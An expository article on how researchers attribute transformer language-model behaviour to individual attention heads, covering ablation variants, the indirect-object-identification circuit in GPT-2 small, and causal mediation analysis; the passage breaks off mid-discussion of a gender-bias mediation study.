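# Ablation and causal mediation as ways of attributing a model's behaviour to attention heads

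## What an attention head does and where one can intervene on it

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, that carry information from one word of a text to another. Even a small model has well over a hundred. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, want to know which heads produce a given behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. They mostly use two methods. In ablation, they remove a head and measure how the output changes. In causal mediation analysis, which is borrowed from the statistics of cause and effect, they change the prompt and work out how much of the resulting change in the output passes through the head.

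Every attention head produces a table of weights showing which words it draws on. The weights can suggest what a head is for, but they cannot establish that the output depends on it, so ablation and causal mediation test this by experimenting on the running network. For some years researchers took the weights as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this assumption was undermined. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that drastically different weights could give identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that deleting a heavily weighted word often made little difference.

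### The computation in one head

A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token plus an embedding of its position, and every layer then adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. A head "reads from" the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix, and "writes to" it by adding a vector.

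Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, a vector of $d$ numbers. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compress that vector to a much smaller size $d_h$, and the fourth, $W_O$, expands the result back to size $d$. The head begins by computing a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one:

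$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head then mixes the values according to the pattern, and the output matrix converts the mixture into a vector that the layer can add to the stream:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

All the heads in a layer do this in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs: $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \sum_h h_i$. Textbooks usually describe the layer as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same sum, so an experimenter can remove one head's term and leave the other heads' outputs in that layer unchanged. The attention layer is followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately,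 so only attention heads move information between positions.

Substituting the values into the last equation gives $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, which separates the head into two parts. The query and key matrices (the "QK circuit") determine which positions the head reads from. The product $W_O W_V$, usually written $W_{OV}$ (the "OV circuit"), determines what it moves from those positions. The QK circuit is easier to study. As *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes, anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, but the content a head moves is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name.

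So a head's output can change for two quite different reasons. Suppose a different prompt turns $x$ into $x'$ and the pattern $A$ into $A'$. A line of algebra gives

$$h'_i - h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}(x'_j - x_j) \;+\; \sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, W_{OV}\, x'_j$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of reading new content with the old attention pattern, and the right-hand sum is the effect of reading from different positions. An experimenter can isolate the left-hand sum by recording the pattern on one run and holding it fixed on the next, which Elhage and colleagues call freezing the attention patterns. With its pattern frozen, a head is a linear function of the residual stream.

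Changing only a head's attention pattern can reverse which answer it favours, as an example with invented numbers shows. Take the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and suppose a head at the final "to" copies names. Full attention to a name would add 5 to that name's logit, the model's raw score for it as the next token. Suppose also that the head compares its query with the three name positions only. If the comparisons come out at 2 for "Mary" and 0 for each "John", the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the head adds 3.9 to Mary and 1.1 to John. If the query changes so that all three comparisons come out at 0, each position gets a third of the weight. Since John occurs twice, the head now adds 3.3 to John and 1.7 to Mary, favouring the wrong answer with the same output matrix.

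### What later heads read, and what goes around them

In that example, something upstream had to shape the query. Each head adds its output to the stream, and heads in later layers can read that output at three points. If an earlier head's output passes through a later head's $W_Q$, it alters what the later head looks for. If it passes through $W_K$, it alters which positions match. Both change the later head's attention pattern. If it passes through $W_V$, it alters the content that the later head moves. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, and they distinguish V-composition from the other two. Two heads that compose through values relay information in two hops, and one can treat the pair as a single "virtual" head. A pair cannot be reduced this way when one head changes where the other attends.

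A head's output need not pass through any later head, however. Every layer adds to the stream and leaves what was already there in place, so there is always a route around it, the skip connection. A network with two blocks makes the point. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use one as their running case. With blocks $f_0$ and $f_1$ and input $x$, the output is

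$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input appears four times on the right, once for each route to the output: around both blocks, through $f_0$ only, through $f_1$ only, and through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. Each further block doubles the number of routes. What $f_0$ computes therefore reaches the output both directly, by addition, and indirectly, through $f_1$. A head in an early layer of a real model has an enormous number of such routes. Most probably contribute little, but the architecture alone doesn't determine which ones matter.

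### The running example and the logit difference

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. An opening clause introduces two people. A second clause repeats one of them, the subject, as the giver of something, and the model has to supply the other, the indirect object, which in the running sentence is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in single-token names, places and objects, and either name could come first in the opening clause.

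Researchers still regularly use this task in GPT-2 small as a test case, although the model is tiny by present standards and the task is very narrow. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, built a new method around the same sentence because earlier work had already documented which heads take part. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the more practical reasons that the answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and that the templates vary along dimensions the experimenter controls.

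To measure performance, Wang and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

This logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The 2026 audit reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The most likely explanation is that the audit used a stricter count, requiring the right name to rank above every other word and not just above the wrong name. Wang and colleagues' average probability for the correct name, 49%, is consistent with this.

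There are good reasons to prefer this measure to a plain probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that it suits the way a transformer is built. The model obtains its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one vector $u$ per token, so that

$$\mathrm{LD} = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{end}})$$

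where LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream, and $x_{\text{end}}$ is the stream at the last position. That stream is a sum, so apart from the rescaling, the logit difference is a sum too, with one term for each component that wrote to the last position. A head's term is its direct contribution to the logits: what it adds without passing through any later head or MLP. Probabilities do not divide up like this. By Heimersheim and Nanda's reckoning, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the model stood before.

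Subtracting also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as components that only predict that some name comes next. But the difference increases whether Mary's logit rises or John's falls, so an intervention that only damages the model can look like an improvement if the model originally favoured John. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the two logits separately.

### Matched prompts

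The clean prompt is one that elicits the behaviour. Mediation experiments also need a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the clean one in the feature under study and in as little else as possible. Many papers call this second prompt "corrupted", which is a little misleading when it is a well-formed sentence. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) make the counterfactual prompt by replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object's name, which gives "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now John. Other researchers have instead added random noise to the embeddings of the key words, but this produces an input unlike any the model was trained on, and the noised input has no right answer of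 its own.

The choice of partner determines what the experiment can show. The table below adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the running example sentence and adds a variant used by Wang and colleagues, which swaps the two opening names.

| Change to the clean prompt | Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John; John | Mary | Nothing |
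| New names in the same roles | Anna, Paul; Paul | Anna | Who the people are |
| The other person gives | Mary, John; Mary | John | The answer's identity and its position |
| Names exchanged throughout | John, Mary; Mary | John | The answer's identity only |
| Opening names exchanged | John, Mary; John | Mary | The answer's position only |
| A third person gives | Mary, John; Anna | Unsettled | Whether any name occurs twice |
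| Three unrelated names | Paul, Anna; Claire | Unsettled | All the names, and whether any occurs twice |

An experiment with a matched pair of prompts measures a head's importance only for the difference between them. A head that tracks where the repeated name first appeared, but not which name it is, will give much the same output on the clean prompt and on one with the names exchanged throughout, so an experiment with that pair would miss it. The same head stands out when only the opening names are exchanged. A head that responds to something all these sentences share, such as the fact that "gave a drink to" calls for a person, will hardly register with any of the pairs.

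For most of their work, Wang and colleagues used the three-name version, which keeps the sentence's grammar but removes the repetition the task depends on.

### The 26 heads

A circuit is a set of components and connections between them that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

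| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down where it stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that information and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
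| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the name movers' work if an experimenter removes those heads |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence. Together, the classes find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The invented copying head from earlier was a crude name mover. It shows why the discarding step is needed, since a head that copied names without guidance would favour John because his name appears twice.

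The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous token heads act on the keys of the induction heads by labelling "went" as the word that came after "John". The duplicate token and induction heads act on the values of the S-inhibition heads, which pass the information to the final position. The S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers. Only some of the 26 heads write the answer into the logits, and the rest contribute by affecting other heads.

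Some of these labels are less certain than others. Three of the heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have such diffuse attention patterns that Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" members of their classes. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they describe as speculation their suggestion that the negative name movers might help the model hedge its predictions. They also built the circuit from attention heads only, running some tests on the MLPs but leaving a closer study of the MLPs' role to future work. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions in much more detail than what happens to it at each position.

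### Fixing an activation

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on the way to its output. An experimenter intervenes on an activation by overwriting it with a chosen value and letting the network recompute everything downstream. Such activations include the residual stream at one layer and position, a head's output at one or all positions, its attention pattern, and its query, key or value separately. Overwriting the residual stream disturbs everything that earlier layers have written at that position. Overwriting a head's output targets only that head, and overwriting only its query does not change the content it would move from each position.

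$\mathrm{LD}(x;\, h \leftarrow z)$ denotes the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $x$ with the output of head $h$ held at $z$. The two families of method differ in their choice of $z$. In an ablation, $z$ represents the head's absence, and might be zero or the head's average output over many prompts. In activation patching, the usual form of mediation analysis in language models, $z$ is the same head's output on the matched prompt.

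Recomputing the rest of the network has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Go back to the network with two blocks, write $a$ for the output of $f_0$, and replace it with $z$. The output changes by

$$(z - a) \;+\; \big[f_1(x + z) - f_1(x + a)\big]$$

The part in round brackets is the change in what the block adds directly to the output. The part in square brackets is the later block's response, which can have either sign because it may carry the disturbance further or cancel some of it. A single measurement at the output gives only the sum of the two parts, so two heads can have the same total even when their separate parts are quite different.

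Describing a head therefore takes more than one kind of experiment. Ablation shows what the output loses without the head. Tracing the head's effect from the words it attends to through to the logits requires matched prompts, and often interventions that let a changed value reach only some parts of the network.

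## Ablation: what removing a head measures

When $z$ stands for a head's absence, the average loss in the output measure over a set of prompts is the head's ablation effect:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x;\, h \leftarrow z)\big]$$

A positive effect means the model does better with the head than without it, and a negative effect means it does worse. Many researchers replace the logit difference with another measure, such as accuracy or the log-probability of the right answer. To use the formula, researchers have to choose a value of $z$ and a measure, and the result can depend heavily on both.

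### Origins in pruning

The method became common among researchers who wanted smaller models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set each head's term in the layer's sum to zero, one head at a time, in an English–French translation model and in BERT, a 2018 language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed individually, and in 4 of those 8 cases quality improved. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and removing any single encoder head lowered that score by at most 0.53 points.

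Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, and 40% of BERT's, without noticeably hurting performance, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Keeping only the best head in the last of the layers that connect the translation to its source sentence lowered the translation score by 13.56 points. To choose which heads to remove, ranking them by how sensitive the loss was to a small change in each switch worked better than ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model", a qualification that matters because heads that can be removed individually cannot always be removed together.

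In the same year, Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model by training a gate on each head. Kadem and Zheng report that the pruned model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the original with 21% of the attention parameters left. Their review's figures warrant some caution, because it cites Michel and colleagues for the claim that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed, while Michel and colleagues' own figure is 40%.

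Pruning a model only requires knowing which heads can be removed. Interpretability researchers adopted the same procedure to find out what the remaining heads do, and for that purpose the choice of what replaces a removed head matters much more.

### Four versions of absence

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual replacements for a head's output and proposes a new one. In the table, $a(x)$ is the head's output on prompt $x$, and $x'$ is another prompt drawn at random from the same task.

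| Ablation | Replacement $z$ | What "absence" means |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The head writes nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(x')]$ | The head writes its average output, whatever the prompt |
| Resample | $a(x')$ | The head responds to some other prompt |
| Optimal | The constant $a^*$ that does the least harm | The head writes the fixed vector that the rest of the model copes with best |

In all four methods, the replacement carries no information about the prompt. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Adding random noise to a head's output is only partial ablation, because some of the original signal survives. Inserting the head's output from a matched prompt, which they call counterfactual ablation, is also partial, because the two prompts share most of their words.

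Li and Janson never ablate the first position, which holds the same padding token on every prompt. Heads often attend there when nothing else in the text matches their query, and Li and Janson regard this position as part of the architecture. Mean ablation also requires a choice of prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used their three-name sentences, so the mean contained no information about a repeated name. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own value, so mean ablation removes nothing there. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions.

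For optimal ablation, they measure harm by how far the ablated model's predictions move from those of the intact model:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x;\, h \leftarrow a)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's probability distribution over next tokens, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

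The versions can give completely different results for the same head. In an invented example, a head writes the same vector on every prompt in a set where "Mary" is always right and "John" always wrong. The vector adds 1 to the logit difference, and no later component reads it. Zero ablation removes the vector, so the effect is 1. Mean ablation and resampling both replace the vector with an identical one, so the effect is 0. Optimal ablation also gives 0, because the existing vector already does no harm.

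Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, describe the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from the average on a given prompt:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts of the head's output, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. In the invented case, zero ablation correctly gives 1, because the model would favour Mary by 1 less without the head. Mean ablation correctly gives 0, because the head's output doesn't depend on the prompt. The first result is the one needed for deciding which heads to delete, and the second for finding the heads that identify who received the drink.

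Mean ablation gives 0 here because the head always writes the same vector. Helping by the same amount on every prompt would not be enough. Suppose the names vary, and a second head adds 1 to the logit difference whichever name is right. It must write different vectors on different prompts. If each name is right as often as it is wrong, the average of those vectors favours neither the right name nor the wrong one, and mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 1 on average, as zero ablation does. Both heads help by the same amount on every prompt, so only mean ablation distinguishes them.

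### From harm to function

Researchers often reason that if removing a head harms a behaviour, the head performs that behaviour. The inference needs five premises:

1. The experimenter changed this head and nothing else.
2. The replacement is a fair stand-in for the head's absence.
3. The metric can register the change.
4. The harm is specific to the behaviour.
5. The rest of the model carried on as before.

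The last of these fails when other heads compensate for the loss, as the backup name movers do. An experimenter can check the other four with ablations alone, but checking this one requires a different kind of experiment.

### Whether only one head changed

A single misplaced line of code can prevent even the seemingly simple step of removing one head and leaving the others alone. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a line while auditing an existing program and measured its effect.

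GPT-2 small's software joins the results of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one list of 768, then multiplies the list by the output matrix. The result is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, which also has 768 numbers. Each head has its own 64 numbers in the list, but the multiplication mixes all 12 heads into every number of the result. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication therefore removes that head. Setting 64 numbers to zero afterwards, as the faulty program did, deletes a slice of the whole layer's output and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place. The mistake is easy to make because the software returns the attention block's output only after the multiplication.

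Huang compared the two interventions on a copying task. Each prompt gives four common words and a full stop, then repeats the first three words, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty intervention had a correlation of 0.057 with those measured by the correct one, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap.

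A researcher using the faulty program would have picked heads almost at random. The results would not have looked wrong, because the faulty intervention still changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking. Huang guards against this error with automatic tests that check that the program zeroes only the requested head's numbers, and does so before the multiplication. One faulty program is little evidence of how many published results contain the same error.

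### Whether the replacement is fair

Zeroing a head can give later layers an input unlike anything they met in training. Huang used only zero ablation and names this as a limitation, since part of the measured harm could come from the unfamiliar input. Li and Janson consider this objection too coarse, because a network's activations nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that never occurred in training. They instead distinguish two kinds of harm by how the replacement affects later computation. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt, while *spoofing* inserts false information. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what other components supply and so produce incoherent activations.

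They illustrate this with a model that has only two possible prompts, answers each correctly with probability 1, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other prompt, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the component contributed the same information in both cases.

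The argument for optimal ablation follows from this. Every total ablation deletes all the head's information about the prompt, so if one constant does more harm than another, deletion cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. Random replacements cannot do better than the best constant, because their expected harm is an average of the harm done by constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

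They then compared the methods on indirect object identification, using GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs. They measured harm by the same divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Ablation | Mean harm per component | Optimal ablation's harm as a share of this (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
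| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If Li and Janson are right, spoofing accounts for nearly nine tenths of what zero ablation measures for the typical component. The last column shows that the choice of ablation method also changes how components rank. It is weaker evidence that optimal ablation ranks them correctly, because nobody knows the true ranking and the standard of comparison, counterfactual ablation, is itself another method. Li and Janson use it because they consider it the best earlier measure of deletion where good matched prompts exist.

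More seriously, optimal ablation may understate what a head does. Li and Janson concede that a well-chosen constant could activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That argument is not very reassuring for indirect object identification, which has eight backup name movers. Li and Janson also point out that some components may have no neutral value. If a component's output always conveys specific information, any constant put in its place will convey false information.

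An optimal ablation effect is safest to read as a lower bound, because no replacement independent of the prompt can do less harm by this measure. A large effect is therefore not the result of an unlucky choice of $z$, but a small effect is harder to interpret.

Training the model with components switched off at random could make zero a fair replacement, because later layers would learn to treat a zero as "no information". Li and Janson point out that retraining produces a different model from the one under study. They add that it encourages the new model to spread each job over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

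Choosing an ablation method is harder for longer and less regular tasks. Park and colleagues give a rare direct comparison of methods on such tasks, using small models that produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. They identified "reasoning heads", which appeared in a model's circuit after it had trained on a stronger model's reasoning but not in its predecessor's circuit. Mean ablation needs an average over comparable positions, which they could not easily construct for mathematics problems that differ in length, content and stage of reasoning.

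In a pilot on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), Park and colleagues applied mean ablation to five reasoning heads, and separately to five heads from the circuit of the model's predecessor. Both sets lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation hardly separated the two sets, they used zero ablation for their main experiments. On the same competition, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the predecessor's heads lowered it to 53.0, the opposite of what one might expect. The comparison is rough because the sets in the main experiments ranged from about five to ten heads.

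Clearer separation between two groups of heads is a weak reason to trust a method. If Li and Janson are right about zero ablation, some of the separation could reflect how much each group's absence disrupts later layers. Park and colleagues call their use of zero ablation an intentionally aggressive test, and take a large drop as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is complete removal.

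### Whether the metric can register the change

Accuracy, the most natural measure of performance, is often a poor one for ablation. Huang also tested GPT-2 small on simple additions, and it got none of 200 right. Its accuracy could not fall any further, so by that measure no head could matter for addition. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, but accuracy can miss damage there too. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation could lower that to 30% without changing accuracy, as long as no other word became more likely than the right one. Log-probability was free to rise or fall on both tasks, and Huang used it for all the later comparisons.

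Small test sets cause a related difficulty. When Park and colleagues zeroed the reasoning heads in their smaller model, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. The examination has 30 problems, so this is a difference of one problem.

A broad measure such as a BLEU score can hide a head's narrow function. It averages over thousands of ordinary sentences, so a head that deals with one rare construction would barely affect it. Huang notes that although Michel and colleagues could prune many heads, this does not show that those heads did nothing specific.

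The measure also determines whether we can tell helpful heads from harmful ones. Ablating a negative name mover should raise the logit difference if nothing compensates, giving a negative effect. Li and Janson's measure is never negative, because it counts any departure from the intact model's predictions as a loss, so that score alone cannot distinguish a negative name mover from a name mover. Li and Janson prefer it partly because a circuit should reproduce what the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

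### Whether the harm is specific

Removing a head can destroy a behaviour because the model needs that head for almost everything. As a control, Park and colleagues zeroed heads from the circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and then ran four other tests: two mathematics examinations, the AMC problems, and a set of graduate-level science questions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four scores fell to zero, far lower than when the reasoning heads were removed. It seems much more likely that the small model could no longer produce coherent text than that the trivia heads do the mathematics, as one would conclude by inferring a head's function from the harm its removal causes. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of ablation raised the scores on both mathematics examinations and slightly lowered the other two.

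Huang's experiment has the most careful controls of those described here. Huang selected heads using half of the 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half, so that chance features of the prompts used for selection could not inflate the result. The 144 heads ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974. The five heads with the largest effects were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. On the test half, removing one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third.

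To judge whether 0.412 is large, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and their average effect was 0.029. Huang drew another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads, in case those layers contain more influential heads, and these averaged 0.051. No set in either group had an effect as large as that of the selected five (p = 0.001 for both comparisons, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws), so the selected heads clearly matter for copying.

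The evidence that these heads matter especially for copying is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139, so removing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27. Random sets of heads averaged 0.011, but they varied enough that 0.139 was not very unusual (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the outcome. Removing the heads still hurt copying more than removing random heads did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, however, the heads passed the same test, with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001).

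The identity of the selected heads also suggests that they are general-purpose. Three of the five are in the first layer. None is among the four induction heads in the circuit for indirect object identification, even though induction heads copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Perhaps several induction heads share this work, so that removing one has little effect, while the whole network depends on the first layer. Huang's data are not enough to tell. The comparison also uses only one control task, which the model cannot do at all. A task that the model performs well without copying would have been a more informative control.

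Michel and colleagues repeated their ablations on text from other domains and found that the effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5, which is good evidence that the heads' importance was not an artefact of one test set. However, both datasets in each pair posed the same task, so a control is still needed to show whether a head contributes to that task in particular or to processing text in general.

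### What a sound result establishes

An ablation that passes all these checks shows how much the model's performance on this task depends on the head's output when everything downstream is free to respond. Replacing the output with zero measures dependence on everything the head writes, while replacing it with the mean measures dependence on how the output varies with the prompt. Huang claims this dependence for the five heads in GPT-2 small but explicitly does not claim that they compute the copying.

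An ablation effect is a single number that combines every route from the head to the output, so it does not identify a pathway. The invented copying head described above shows how this can mislead. It raised Mary's logit relative to John's by nearly 3 when its query matched "Mary", but raised John's relative to Mary's by more than 1.5 when its query matched nothing in particular. Suppose an earlier head supplies the query, and zeroing it spreads the copying head's attention evenly. Removing the copying head then reduces Mary's lead over John by nearly 3, while removing the earlier head reduces it by about 4.5, because the copying head now promotes John. Ranked by ablation effect, the earlier head is more important, although it adds nothing directly to either name's logit.

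Removing both heads causes a drop of nearly 3 again, because an absent copying head cannot promote the wrong name. Together, the three results show that the two heads' effects are not independent, but not whether the earlier head acts on the copying head's query, key or value, or whether a third head lies between them. To find that out, an experimenter has to control what each later head receives.

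## Mediation: how much of a prompt's effect passes through a head

Ablation measures what a model loses without a head, whatever the head was responding to. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of a particular change to the prompt passes through the head. Statisticians developed its definitions for treatments that affect an outcome through several pathways at once, and these definitions apply to language models almost unchanged.

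### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, explains the definitions with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, and aspirin may have its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, an intermediate cause on one of the routes from the drug to recovery. Pearl separates three quantities:

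- The total effect is the difference in recovery between taking the drug and not taking it.
- The natural direct effect is the difference the drug makes when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.
- The natural indirect effect is the difference made by withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

For an attention head, the change of prompt takes the place of the drug, the head's output takes the place of the aspirin, and the logit difference is the outcome. Let $Y(p, q)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $p$ while the experimenter holds the head's output at its value on prompt $q$. With $x$ as the clean prompt, and the counterfactual prompt $x'$ as the starting point for the comparison, Pearl's definitions become

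$$\text{total} = Y(x, x) - Y(x', x')$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(x, x') - Y(x', x')$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(x', x) - Y(x', x')$$

In the running example, the outcome is Mary's logit minus John's in every run, even if the counterfactual prompt makes John the right answer.

Robins and Greenland had already defined the direct effect in 1992, calling it "pure". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition and renamed the effect "natural". Robins and Greenland also defined a "total indirect effect", $Y(x, x) - Y(x, x')$, which keeps the clean prompt and changes only the head's value. Pearl's indirect effect keeps the counterfactual prompt instead, and the two indirect effects can differ widely.

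In medicine, these quantities are hard to measure because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Researchers need extra assumptions to estimate them. With a network, an experimenter can avoid those assumptions by running it on both prompts, recording the head's output each time, and then rerunning it on one prompt with the head's output from the other.

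The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the extra aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, although the patient recovers when treated. The whole effect depends on having both together, and this joint part is the interaction. A linear model has no interaction, so its direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

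### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In mediation analysis, the direct effect is the prompt's effect on the output through paths that bypass the head. Interpretability researchers often use the same phrase for the head's effect on the logits through paths that bypass later components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in both senses.

The two quantities can be very different for the same head. A head that affects the answer only by changing where later heads attend makes no direct contribution to the logits. But when this head is the mediator, the direct effect of a prompt change includes whatever the change does through all the other heads, and could be almost the entire total effect. A researcher who mistook this large direct effect for the head's direct contribution would wrongly conclude that the head writes strongly into the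 logits.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first attempt to apply these definitions to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal interpretability, credits it with popularising the idea of giving each head a causal importance score.

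To study heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with two continuations. "Was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, and "was screaming" makes sense if "she" is the farmer. They measured bias as the probability of the second continuation divided by the probability of the first. They then measured the effects of changing "she" to "he", expressing each as a proportional change in this ratio, so an effect of 0.25 means the ratio rose by a quarter.

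They replaced only a head's attention weights, not its whole output, taking the weights from the "he" sentence while the rest of the model ran on the "she" sentence. The indirect effects they measured therefore include the influence of where a head attends but not of changes in the content it moves.

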